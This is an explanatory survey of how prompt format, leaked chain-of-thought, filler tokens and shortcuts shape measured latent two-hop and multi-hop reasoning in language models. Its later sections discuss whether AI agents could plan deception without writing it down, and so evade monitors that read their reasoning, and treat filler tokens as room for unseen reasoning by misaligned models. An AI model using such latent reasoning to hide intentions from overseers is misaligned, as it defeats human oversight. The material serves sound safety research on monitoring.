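# How prompt format shapes measured answers in tests of factual recall and latent reasoning in language models

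## How a test prompt produces a score

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Researchers and companies test what a model knows and how well it reasons by giving it questions and counting correct answers. Each question is part of a prompt, which is the whole text the model has to continue. The prompt also contains instructions about the answer, perhaps some solved examples, labels such as "Question:", and sometimes the first words of the reply. Prompt format means everything in the prompt except the content of the question.

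Format affects scores mainly by influencing whether the model writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers or gives an immediate answer. This matters most in tests of factual recall and latent reasoning. Factual recall tests are meant to measure parametric knowledge, which is the facts stored in a model's weights (the numbers set during training) rather than supplied in the prompt. Latent reasoning tests are meant to measure whether the model can combine facts or steps internally, so their scores don't measure that ability if the model writes the steps out.

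### Why written steps add computation

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires one forward pass, in which the input runs once through a fixed stack of layers and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), information can travel at most as many steps within one pass as the network has layers. A reply of 100 tokens takes 100 passes in sequence, and the written tokens carry results from one pass to the next.

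Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured how much computation a model can do between one readable token and the next. They counted the elementary operations, such as additions, in the longest chain where each operation depends on the one before. For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, their upper bounds range from 4,490 operations for the smallest version they examined to 11,662 for the largest. These bounds are little guide to how much useful reasoning the models can do between tokens.

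*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that without written steps, a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of constant depth can handle however long the input grows. With T written steps, the transformer can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it does not show whether a particular model can join two facts in one pass.

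A two-hop question requires a model to find one fact before it can look up a second. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The model must identify the performer as John Lennon, then Lennon's spouse as Yoko Ono. To answer immediately, it must complete both lookups in that order before it writes the first word of its reply. If the network stores the first fact in its 20th layer and the second in its 10th, it retrieves "John Lennon" too late to use the name in the second lookup. A model that writes "John Lennon" first avoids this problem because the name is fed back in as input, so the second lookup can use every layer.

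### One question from prompt to grade

Suppose a tester wants an immediate answer to the Imagine question. The prompt opens with a system instruction, a text that stands ahead of the conversation. For questions about real people and works, Balesni and colleagues used "Answer the following question with a single noun phrase, without any reasoning", and told the model to give its best guess if the answer was ambiguous. (Lennon married twice, so ambiguity matters even here.)

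Few-shot examples may follow. These are solved questions, often laid out as earlier turns in which the assistant has already answered. In their experiments with invented facts, Balesni and colleagues used the same 20 examples for every test question. After the test question, the tester can add a prefill, the opening words of a reply that the model must continue. The model then generates tokens until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

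The last step is answer extraction, in which a rule or program finds the final answer in the output and grades it. For the real-world questions, Balesni and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, judge whether the reply contained the content of a reference answer, regardless of style or grammar. Under that rule, both "Yoko Ono" and "John Lennon performed it, and he married Yoko Ono" pass, although the second reply includes a written intermediate step. In the experiments with invented facts, they also checked that a correct reply did not name the middle entity.

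Even a clean, correct "Yoko Ono" may not show latent reasoning. Many texts about the song mention her, so a model could have learned to connect the two names directly. For this reason, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training text in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* A wrong answer is ambiguous too, since the model may lack one of the facts. Balesni and colleagues therefore reported two-hop results on real facts only where the model had answered both single questions correctly.

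The table gives the Imagine question in five forms. The replies are illustrations of what one would expect from a chat model with no separate reasoning phase, and were not measured.

| Addition to the question | Likely reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse was Yoko Ono." | Chat models learn to reply in full sentences, and a full sentence often states the middle fact on the way |
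| "Think step by step" | Lennon first, then his marriages, then a final answer | The instruction makes written steps the likeliest continuation |
| "Answer with the name only" | "Yoko Ono", sometimes with an explanation attached | The instruction competes with the habit of explaining |
| Examples with bare answers | A bare name | The earlier turns set a pattern, and the likeliest continuation keeps to it |
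| Reply prefilled with "Answer:" | A name straight away | The usual place for steps has already gone by |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. Giving no instruction about the form of the answer is also a choice of format, and it allows many models to write out some reasoning.

Format also seems to change which facts the network retrieves. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) reports on units inside three small open models whose activity rises when the model expresses a given fact. It compares their activity on two-hop questions with a baseline, which is their activity when a question called for that fact alone. In Mistral-7B, the units for the first fact were 10.8% less active than the baseline when the model answered without steps, 11.6% more active when the prompt asked for steps, and 17.4% more active with worked examples.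 For the second fact the differences were −11.8%, −8.5% and +2.4%, so a request for steps alone raised activity only slightly. This interpretation depends on the study's premise that the same units carry a fact in every context.

### History: the origin of step-by-step prompting

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that large models wrote out reasoning steps and solved more problems when the prompt included worked examples with written steps (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*). The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). At that time, the difficulty was getting models to write out reasoning at all.

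Reasoning models now write long chains of thought without being asked, because their developers train them to, largely by rewarding correct final answers. Some models have a reasoning mode, a setting that makes the model write a reasoning trace before it replies. The default can change between versions. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request that leaves the setting out runs without thinking on Claude Opus 4.8 and with "adaptive thinking" on Claude Opus 5. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* explains that the amount of reasoning in this mode varies with the complexity of each request. The same test prompt can therefore yield immediate answers from one version and reasoned answers from the next, and harder questions in a test may get more reasoning than easy ones.

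### Means of preventing written reasoning

Simply telling a model to answer without reasoning often fails. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) disabled the reasoning setting and told models to answer arithmetic problems immediately with "just the number". In one variant, the models had to write out counting before the answer as filler text, which carries no content. In that variant, Claude Opus 4.5 produced explicit reasoning in roughly 60% of outputs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in roughly 90%.

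Few-shot examples with bare answers set a pattern for the model to follow, which is harder to misread than an instruction. Other text in the prompt can still break the pattern. Even with ten such examples, certain filler texts made Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, write at length instead of giving a short answer.

Prefill has the best evidence behind it. When Baherwani and colleagues began Opus 4.5's reply with "Answer:" to stop it from reasoning first, the share of its outputs with written reasoning fell below 1%. But testers can use a prefill only where the provider allows it, and the interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not. Even with a prefill, the model can keep writing after its first answer and change it, in which case the score depends on which answer the extraction rule picks.

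A length limit of a few tokens leaves no room for reasoning steps. It also cuts off an answer that opens with "The performer of Imagine is", and the grader marks the fragment wrong. A looser limit leaves room for short reasoning. On Claude Opus 5, the limit covers thinking and reply together, so thinking can use up a small limit before the visible answer begins.

Some testers impose an output structure, such as a form with one field for the answer or a list of permitted tokens. Balesni and colleagues restricted open-weight models to tokens that belonged to valid answers. This prevents the model from writing out intermediate steps, but it also turns an open question into a choice from a list, where a guess has some chance of being right. A form with a free-text field still lets the model write its reasoning in that field. Not every model accepts every structure. Anthropic's *What's new in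 Claude Opus 5.5* lists forced tool use, in which the developer requires the model to reply through a specified function call, as unsupported.

On many models, switching reasoning mode off works only partly. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model scored 63% and wrote 11,394 tokens on average with thinking on, compared with 24% and 4,062 tokens with thinking off. Answers in that competition are whole numbers of at most three digits, so nearly all of the 4,062 tokens must be something other than the answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off setting of such models as an "unstable halfway mode" and attributes part of the problem to the two modes sharing the same weights.

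Other models may not let testers turn thinking off. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic advises developers who previously disabled thinking to lower the effort level instead, which implies that they can no longer disable it. The thinking text is omitted by default, so a tester who reads only the reply may mistake a two-word answer for an immediate one. On Opus 5, at least, the tester can check the bill for hidden thinking, since Anthropic charges for thinking tokens even when it does not return them. Balesni and colleagues left reasoning models out of their real-world comparison because they could not always suppress the chain of thought.

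### Two opposite errors

Leaked reasoning, meaning written reasoning in a test meant to forbid it, makes the score too high when the grader counts a reasoned answer as an immediate one. Discarding these outputs does not fully fix the problem, because models break the instruction more often on hard problems, which leaves a disproportionate share of answers to easy ones. Baherwani and colleagues discarded every output with visible reasoning, but Opus 4.5 still scored 67.4% on arithmetic in a set-up where 61.1% of its outputs contained reasoning, compared with 57% to 58% in set-ups where 0.3% or less did. Opus 4.6's score without this bias is unknown, because it scored 90.7% in a set-up where about nine in ten outputs contained reasoning, and prefill was not available as a check.

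Leakage can also be mistaken for progress in training. Several groups have trained models in their no-thinking mode and seen scores rise. According to *Thinking Leakage* (2026), one group took such a gain in Qwen3-4B as a sign that training had unlocked latent reasoning ability. The paper objects that the model could already reason in its thinking mode, so doing the same in no-thinking mode is not a new ability. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) supports this objection with interventions on weights, activations and attention heads, and attributes a large part of the improvement to leakage. Output length is therefore better evidence of what a model did than a "thinking off" label in a results table, which only describes a setting.

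The opposite error, a score that is too low, can occur when the model has not met the format before or the prompt explains it badly. The model may have the answer but not give it in the form the grader expects. Qwen3.5-397B, run on the researchers' own machines, got 0.0% of four-digit multiplications right without examples and 90.6% with ten. Baherwani and colleagues take the zero to mean that the model cannot solve the task unaided. That seems doubtful, because ten problems with only their answers don't show how to multiply. The examples more likely showed the model what a reply should look like, though only the failed outputs could confirm this.

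Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Every measure that prevents leaked reasoning also makes the prompt less like the conversations a chat model saw in training, and every change that lets the model reply in its usual way gives it more room to write out steps. When a strict format produces a low score, researchers therefore need to check whether the wrong answers are false or only unreadable. When a loose format produces a high score, they need to check the responses for written steps.

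## Two-hop questions about invented facts

When a model immediately gives a correct answer about real people, such as "Yoko Ono", it may only be repeating a link from its training text. Inventing the facts rules this out. If no text has connected a person called Russ with a city called Showing, a model that immediately names the city must have combined two facts. Balesni and colleagues used invented facts in their main experiment for this reason. They also trained the models in the answer format they later tested, so an unfamiliar prompt can't explain a low score.

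### Design of the experiment

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. They wrote up to four question-answer pairs for each triplet. Two ask for a single fact, either who Russ's spouse is or where Hay was born. The other two both ask where Russ's spouse was born, but one answer first identifies the spouse as Hay, while the other gives only the city. They used templates to reword every pair in 30 ways, because a model that sees a fact in only one wording may memorise the sentence without learning the fact.

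For 450 of the triplets, the researchers included all four kinds of pair in the training data, which encouraged the models to learn a general way of combining facts. For the other 243, they included only the single facts and used the two-hop questions as the test. The training data therefore had (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 pairs.

The team fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these pairs. In both training and testing, they used a system prompt to ask for answers either "step by step" or "directly, without any other text before or after your answer". By the time of the test, each model had trained on 13,500 two-hop questions with direct answers (450 triplets, each in 30 wordings).

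### Results with and without written steps

All four models learned the single facts and answered most of the unseen two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they all scored at chance. GPT-4o did worse with steps than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers suspect this is related to how OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches new facts.

Accuracy could miss partial success, since a model might give the right city a higher probability and still name another. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss for the two open models, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer more probability. They compared it with the loss on answers shuffled between test questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models gave the right city no more probability than a random one. This is stronger evidence than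 a score of zero, because it does not depend on what the model writes or how a grader reads it.

Llama 3 8B's score with written steps depended on whether the training data included worked answers. Without them, the model learned the single facts just as well but became much worse at two-hop questions with steps. Its immediate answers stayed at chance level under every training mixture.

### Facts that appear together

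The same models could answer immediately when the two facts appeared together. In one variant, Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a triplet into the same training document, always in logical order. In another, they skipped the fine-tuning and placed the facts in the prompt, shuffled among the facts of ten other triplets. Llama 3 8B scored above chance in both variants.

The two successes mean different things. In a shared document, Russ comes shortly before Showing, so ordinary training can teach the model to predict Showing from Russ without going through Hay. The model may therefore succeed by memorising a direct link. It can't have memorised that link when the facts appear only in the prompt, but then it doesn't have to retrieve either fact from its weights, since it can look back at both sentences while it processes the question.

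Distance between the facts also mattered. Adding details about the couple's height and hobbies between the two sentences made little difference. With facts about three other triplets in between, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten, accuracy dropped to chance, though the loss was still better than random.

Some models also fail to combine facts given in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on newly pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters. The basic prompt had seven short sentences: three gave birth years, three said that one person was born in the same year as another, and one asked the question. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. Other wordings and answer formats did not change the result,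 so prompt format does not seem to explain the failures here.

### The layer-order hypothesis

One possible reason for the failure on separately learned facts is that the network stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, as in the Imagine example. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation. If training spread facts evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%, or higher if the network stores some facts more than once.

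They tested the hypothesis anyway, with Llama 3 8B. They first trained only layers 0 to 12 on the facts about spouses, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and finally all layers on the two-hop questions. They ran this sequence twice to limit forgetting, and also ran a control in which every stage trained all layers. The layer-selective training lowered the test loss slightly, but the loss stayed close to chance level and the model still could not answer the two-hop questions.

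A second intervention added a training objective for the intermediate answer, which researchers call the bridge entity (Hay, in the example). It rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in its tenth layer immediately after the question described it. The model learned to do this for the training questions, but this did not carry over to the test questions.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies more in the form in which facts are stored than in the layers where they are stored. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as input. To answer immediately, the model must use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, but nothing in the training makes the two representations match. This would explain why putting the facts in the right layers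 did not help and why writing out the steps does, since a written "Hay" is both output and input.

### From "curse" to "lessons"

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. It concluded that language models lack a general capability for latent two-hop reasoning and suggested that this might be a fundamental limit.

A further experiment weakened that conclusion. Balesni and colleagues taught a model invented facts that linked fictional people to real entities, and the model had to supply the second fact from pretraining. For example, a taught fact might link an invented person to a real university, and the question would ask when that person's university opened. The model answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps, though accuracy varied widely between categories. Memorisation does not explain these successes,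 because no text could have linked the invented person to the answer.

The revised paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, says that models can do latent two-hop reasoning but fail when both facts are invented and learned separately, and that nobody has a good explanation for the difference. An accuracy of 20% is enough to show that models can do latent two-hop reasoning, though far from reliably.

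### Later work on the cause

Several studies from 2026 support the idea of a mismatch. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on symbolic facts. The models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as the second hop in some training question. They failed if that fact had appeared only on its own, however long they were trained. In a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from an internal representation of the bridge entity.

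None of the facts in the 243 test triplets of Balesni and colleagues had appeared in a two-hop training question. A real fact, by contrast, may well have served as a second hop somewhere in the pretraining data. This could plausibly account for the 20%, but neither study tested it.

The failure also occurs when a model learns to predict every token, as in ordinary pretraining, rather than being fine-tuned or trained on answers alone. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a standard transformer this way on a synthetic corpus. The model answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-hop training examples.

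The most direct evidence for the mismatch comes from a single-author preprint, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026). Shi used fine-tuning to change known facts, for example teaching a model that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After plain fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 54% for the same chains with their original facts. In a fill-in version of the test, Shi took the original model's internal state as it read the new entity's name and copied it into the place where the question describes that entity. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to about 54%, with the rest of the network unchanged. The second lookup evidently still worked once it received the bridge entity in a usable form.

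Shi then trained the model to match this internal state as well, and accuracy on the main test rose to 71%. In the same comparison, the two auxiliary objectives from the "curse" paper, which target the output word or the input word, gave 29% and 26%. The method relies on the original model having an established representation of the bridge entity. The model has one for Japan but not for an invented person called Hay, so the failure with two invented facts remains unresolved.

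### Real facts: the search for latent pathways

Before these experiments, researchers had mostly tested real facts. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of each hop inside the model instead of grading its answers, which avoided the problem of answer format. They used LLaMA-2, a family of open models from 2023, so their figures are now of historical interest. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

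For the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalls the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, at the end of the phrase that describes him. They applied the model's output step to the hidden state there (the list of numbers one layer passes to the next) and took the log-probability of the first token of his name. Then they checked whether this entity recall score was higher for "the singer of 'Superstition'" than for "the singer of 'Thriller'".

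For the second hop, they compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt (P) with its predictions for the plain prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" (Q). Their consistency score is −½H(P, Q) − ½H(Q, P), where H is cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. They nudged the hidden state in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether the consistency score rose.

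By chance, each check would succeed half the time, and both would succeed a quarter of the time. The first hop succeeded in up to 71% of cases in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. The second hop succeeded in 64% of cases in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so it did not improve with size. In the smallest model, both hops succeeded in 46% or 38% of cases, depending on how the researchers altered the prompt. The evidence for the whole pathway was strong in up to 23% of the question types.

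The model writes nothing in a study of this kind, so researchers cannot mistake leaked reasoning for latent reasoning. But the study shows only that a pathway exists and has some influence. The answer the model would give may come from another source, such as a memorised link.

### SOCRATES and the removal of shortcuts

The same five researchers later returned to graded answers with SOCRATES, a dataset of 7,232 two-hop questions. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could reach the correct answer, the United States, through a memorised link with her name, or because that country is a likely answer to any question about Olympic hosts. Yang and colleagues call both of these shortcuts. They removed them in several steps:

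- They dropped questions where another well-known fact links the start to the answer, for instance where the host country is also the person's country of birth.
- They dropped questions where the name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States. To find these, they asked two older models to guess the country from the name alone.
- They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer, under any of their known names, appeared in the same document.
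- During testing, they removed the specific information from each question ("in the year the person was born") and excluded the question for any model that still got the answer right.

The third step is only an approximation, because the training data of most commercial models is secret. To check it, the researchers also excluded pairs that appeared together in Google Search results, but only for questions whose bridge entity is a country. Scores fell by only 3% in relative terms, which suggests that the third step had missed few links.

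To prevent written reasoning, Yang and colleagues turned each question into a sentence with a blank at the end and told the models to "Write down only what goes in the blank." Of the several formats they tried by hand, this one suppressed written steps best. They used no few-shot examples because the choice of examples can bias the answers. Their grader accepted any reply that contained the correct answer, even if it also contained written reasoning, so they excluded a question for a given model if a name of the bridge entity appeared before the answer. They also excluded replies that listed several candidates in the style of a multiple-choice test.

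Under this rule, a reply still counts if it names Linus Pauling before giving the relevant year of birth, because the model could not have used text it had not yet written. The rule would miss a vaguer written step that doesn't name the bridge entity, but such a step would be of little use for the second lookup. Excluding leaks after the fact can still skew the sample, as it did in the arithmetic tests by Baherwani and colleagues.

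The main measure is latent composability, the share of correct immediate answers among questions where the model knows both underlying facts. Of the 41 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best. Both date from 2024, and later models answer more chained questions about real facts without written steps than they do.

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
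| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including city and university | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

With written steps, GPT-4o reached 92.8% overall. The overall figure for immediate answers is hard to interpret by itself because the filters happened to leave a dataset in which 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. A dataset made up mostly of country questions would have made the same models look good at latent reasoning. However, the country figures come from at most 166 questions per model, and the two groups differ in more than the bridge entity. Country questions mostly go on to ask for a national anthem or a country code, while most year questions ask who won a prize, so some of the gap may come from the difference in the second fact.

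Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about countries appear in combination more often in pretraining data, but they did not test this. They found that average composability was about three times as high on a dataset with the same mix of question types but no filters against shortcuts. In Compositional Celebrities, an earlier dataset of two-hop questions, the starting entity and answer appeared together in a single public corpus for 85% of the questions.

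Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1%, no better than before, when it was told to think step by step "only internally" and given a hint to work out the year of birth first. The model seems to have needed a written intermediate result on these questions, which an instruction to reason silently doesn't provide.

A small test with OLMo 7B provides the strongest evidence that pretraining alone can produce latent reasoning. The model's developers have published all of its training data, so the researchers could confirm that the starting entity and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence. The model answered 13 of 110 suitable questions correctly at some point during training, 12 of them only after it had learned both single facts.

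### Spurious successes and spurious failures

After changing their minds, Balesni and colleagues distinguish two kinds of misleading result. A spurious success is a correct answer that looks like latent reasoning but comes from memorisation or a shortcut. A spurious failure is a wrong answer caused by an artificial experiment rather than a lack of ability. Their own first result was partly a spurious failure, because they inferred that models generally lacked the ability from tests on facts the models had learned in an unusual way. Hay appears in only two facts in their data, whereas a real person or city appears in many facts and in different roles.

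Their test on real facts had the opposite weakness. They gave each model up to 1,500 questions. Without writing out intermediate steps, many models scored 0% in most question categories but did reasonably well in a few. The researchers suspected the successes came from facts that appear together in pretraining data. They had excluded questions that a model could answer from part of the wording, but had not searched for texts that mention the first entity and the answer together.

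Protecting against one of these errors can make the other worse. The document search used to build SOCRATES removes pairs of well-known names most often, because they are the most likely to appear on the same page. The remaining questions tend to involve obscure people and institutions, and a model may know such facts well enough to state them but not to combine them. Questions that pair an invented fact with a real one are a reasonable compromise, because the model cannot have memorised a link between the two but has learned the real fact in the normal way.

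### Relevance to oversight

Balesni and colleagues care about this question because of a proposal for supervising AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. Developers could read an agent's written reasoning for signs of harmful intentions. This works only if the agent has to write down the reasoning that matters. If models could not combine even two facts without writing, an agent could hardly work out a complicated deception without writing some of it down. The "curse" paper therefore suggested that severe limits on latent reasoning would make hidden goals less dangerous.

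The later results remove most of that reassurance, and the original finding was less reassuring than it seemed because it concerned facts that a model had learned separately in training. Much of what an agent needs for a harmful plan, such as its instructions, its files and the messages it has received, is in its prompt, and Llama 3 8B could combine facts in its prompt without writing out any reasoning. Balesni and colleagues now advise researchers not to rely on two-hop questions as a model of reasoning in general. They recommend testing oversight directly, by giving agents realistic tasks and measuring whether a monitor that reads their reasoning catches misbehaviour.

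## Chained real facts answered without written steps

Questions about real facts avoid the artificial training that misled Balesni and colleagues, but a model may answer them from a memorised link between the question's subject and its answer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to avoid both problems in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) by chaining well-known but unrelated facts. His "n-hop" questions chain two, three or four facts. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model must recall that Tesla died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. Texts about Tesla are unlikely to mention radon.

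### Building the questions

Most chains start with a fact whose value is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. A template then uses that number in the next question, which may ask for the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus that number. The question after that can ask for the state's motto, flower or number of counties, or for the award winner's year or day of birth. Some of these answers are also numbers, so the chain can continue.

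In one three-hop question, the model must name the flower of the Nth state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and Nebraska's flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered correctly without writing any steps.

The questions use nested brackets, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" The brackets show which part to work out first, which is often unclear in everyday wording. The addition is also easier than it looks, because it only requires writing "19" in front of a two-digit number.

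### Guards and checks

Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that a model that always gave the most likely answer would be right less than 5% of the time. He did the same for the intermediate values. Claude Haiku 3.5, which presumably guesses reasonably well, scored very low on two-hop questions, so guessing does not seem to produce high scores.

He also avoided descriptions that are almost interchangeable with a name. For example, "the 17th US president" appears next to "Andrew Johnson" so often that a question about that president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

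To check the questions, he gave them to Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning allowed. It got 96.8% right overall and more than 95% at each chain length, and the remaining errors looked like real mistakes by the model. It scored 99.7% on the single facts, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain its failures on chains without written steps. He checked the single facts only with this model, though, and an older one such as GPT-4 may fail some chains because it lacks a fact.

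Greenblatt relied on his choice of templates to guard against memorised links, but this does not exclude all of them. Some two-hop questions start from a plain number, such as the one that asks for the motto of the 35th state to join the union. An encyclopedia article about that state, West Virginia, will normally give both its place in the order and its motto, so a model may have memorised the link between them. The document search behind SOCRATES would probably have removed such a question. Questions that start from Tesla or Pushkin are much less likely to have this problem.

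A model can also skip the middle fact without having memorised the answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examined models' internal states during two-step tasks and found that some answers were reached through the intermediate result, while others were reached directly, with no detectable trace of it. The direct route dominates where a linear mapping leads from the representation of the starting word to that of the answer. Such a mapping seems unlikely to connect people to the elements whose atomic numbers match their ages at death, so most of Greenblatt's correct answers probably did involve the middle fact, though his evidence comes only from the models' answers and not from their internal states.

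### Scores with and without filler text

Greenblatt told the models to answer immediately and showed them solved examples that gave only the answers. In some runs he also added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. He put this filler in the prompt, so the models could not replace it with reasoning. When Baherwani and colleagues asked models to write out the counting, the models often reasoned instead.

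| Questions | Model | No filler | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop | Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% |
| Two-hop | Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% |
| Three-hop | Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 34% |
| Three-hop | Claude Opus 4 | 5% | 7% |

Opus 4's three-hop scores are so close to the guessing rate that its two-point gain means little. The other three gains are large. On two-hop questions, accuracy rose smoothly as Greenblatt added filler, and repeating the question several times helped about as much.

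The post opens with the 60% figure and mentions the filler only later, and one reader complained that they had mistaken it for a score without filler. Greenblatt replied that he considers it the most representative figure for judging the risk from misaligned models, since a model at work usually has some tokens in which it could reason unseen. That makes sense for his purpose, but the 46% figure is better for a comparison with SOCRATES, which used no filler.

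GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. In this wider comparison, each model's score is its best result from three formats: filler, five repeats of the question, or neither. Picking the best of three favours lucky results, so the scores are probably slightly too high, but this can't explain the large gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions was about 0.57 times its accuracy on two-hop questions. If accuracy had fallen by the same proportion again at four hops, it would have been about 19%. The sharper drop may mean that the model runs out of layers after about three lookups. But many of the four-hop questions depend on an award winner's day of birth, which may be hard to recall in the middle of a chain.

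Opus 4.5 did worse on these questions than the older Opus 4. Greenblatt guesses that Opus 4.5 is a smaller model, because it costs a third as much to use.

Scores also depended on the choice of facts. When Greenblatt used only facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The new set also changed the solved examples in the prompt, so the cause of Gemini's drop is unclear. Greenblatt suggests, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, whom the new set leaves out. A single percentage for "two-hop reasoning" is therefore of limited use here, as it was for SOCRATES, which mixed countries and years.

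In another test, he put the facts in the prompt, as tables listing every possible value for each hop. With the question and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. So the model can do four lookups in a row in one pass when each only requires finding a matching entry in the text. The bottleneck seems to be retrieving facts from the weights in a usable form, as the experiments with invented facts also suggest.

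### How text without content can help

A transformer processes every token of the prompt in every layer, and at each position it can use information only from earlier positions. It can therefore continue to process the question at the filler tokens and use the results when it writes the answer. This works only if the filler follows the question, because filler placed earlier is processed without any information about the question.

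The extra positions let the network do more computations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of dependent steps, because the number of layers stays the same. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) demonstrated this kind of gain with a very small, four-layer Llama model trained from scratch on an artificial puzzle. The model receives a list of number strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every digit position. For instance, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The puzzle is difficult because the number of possible triples grows with the cube of the list's length.

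A row of dots between the puzzle and the answer lets the model split up the work. At each dot it adds one pair of strings, and in the next layer it checks whether a third string completes the sum. No pair depends on the result of another. The model learned to solve the puzzle perfectly with dots, but without them its accuracy was low, even after five times as many training steps.

The model did not easily learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to mix in training examples whose written steps divided the puzzle into independent parts. When the steps built on each other, as human reasoning usually does, the model failed to learn. Pfau and colleagues also explain why filler can't replace written reasoning in general. Even with a reasonable amount of filler, a transformer can solve only problems suited to constant-depth circuits (here the class TC⁰, which is like AC⁰ but also allows majority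 votes). With enough written steps, it can solve problems outside that class.

Filler's benefit on two-hop questions is therefore a little surprising, because the second lookup cannot start until the first is finished. One reader of Greenblatt's work suggested that the model makes several attempts in parallel, which raises the chance that one succeeds. This would fit the results, but nobody has confirmed it by examining the model's internals.

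### Evidence that the filler itself matters

Filler might also help by making the prompt long and unusual, which could lead the model to treat the question as a test where correct answers matter. The extra positions themselves might contribute nothing. A reader raised this objection to Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics problems, and Greenblatt tested it on Opus 4.5.

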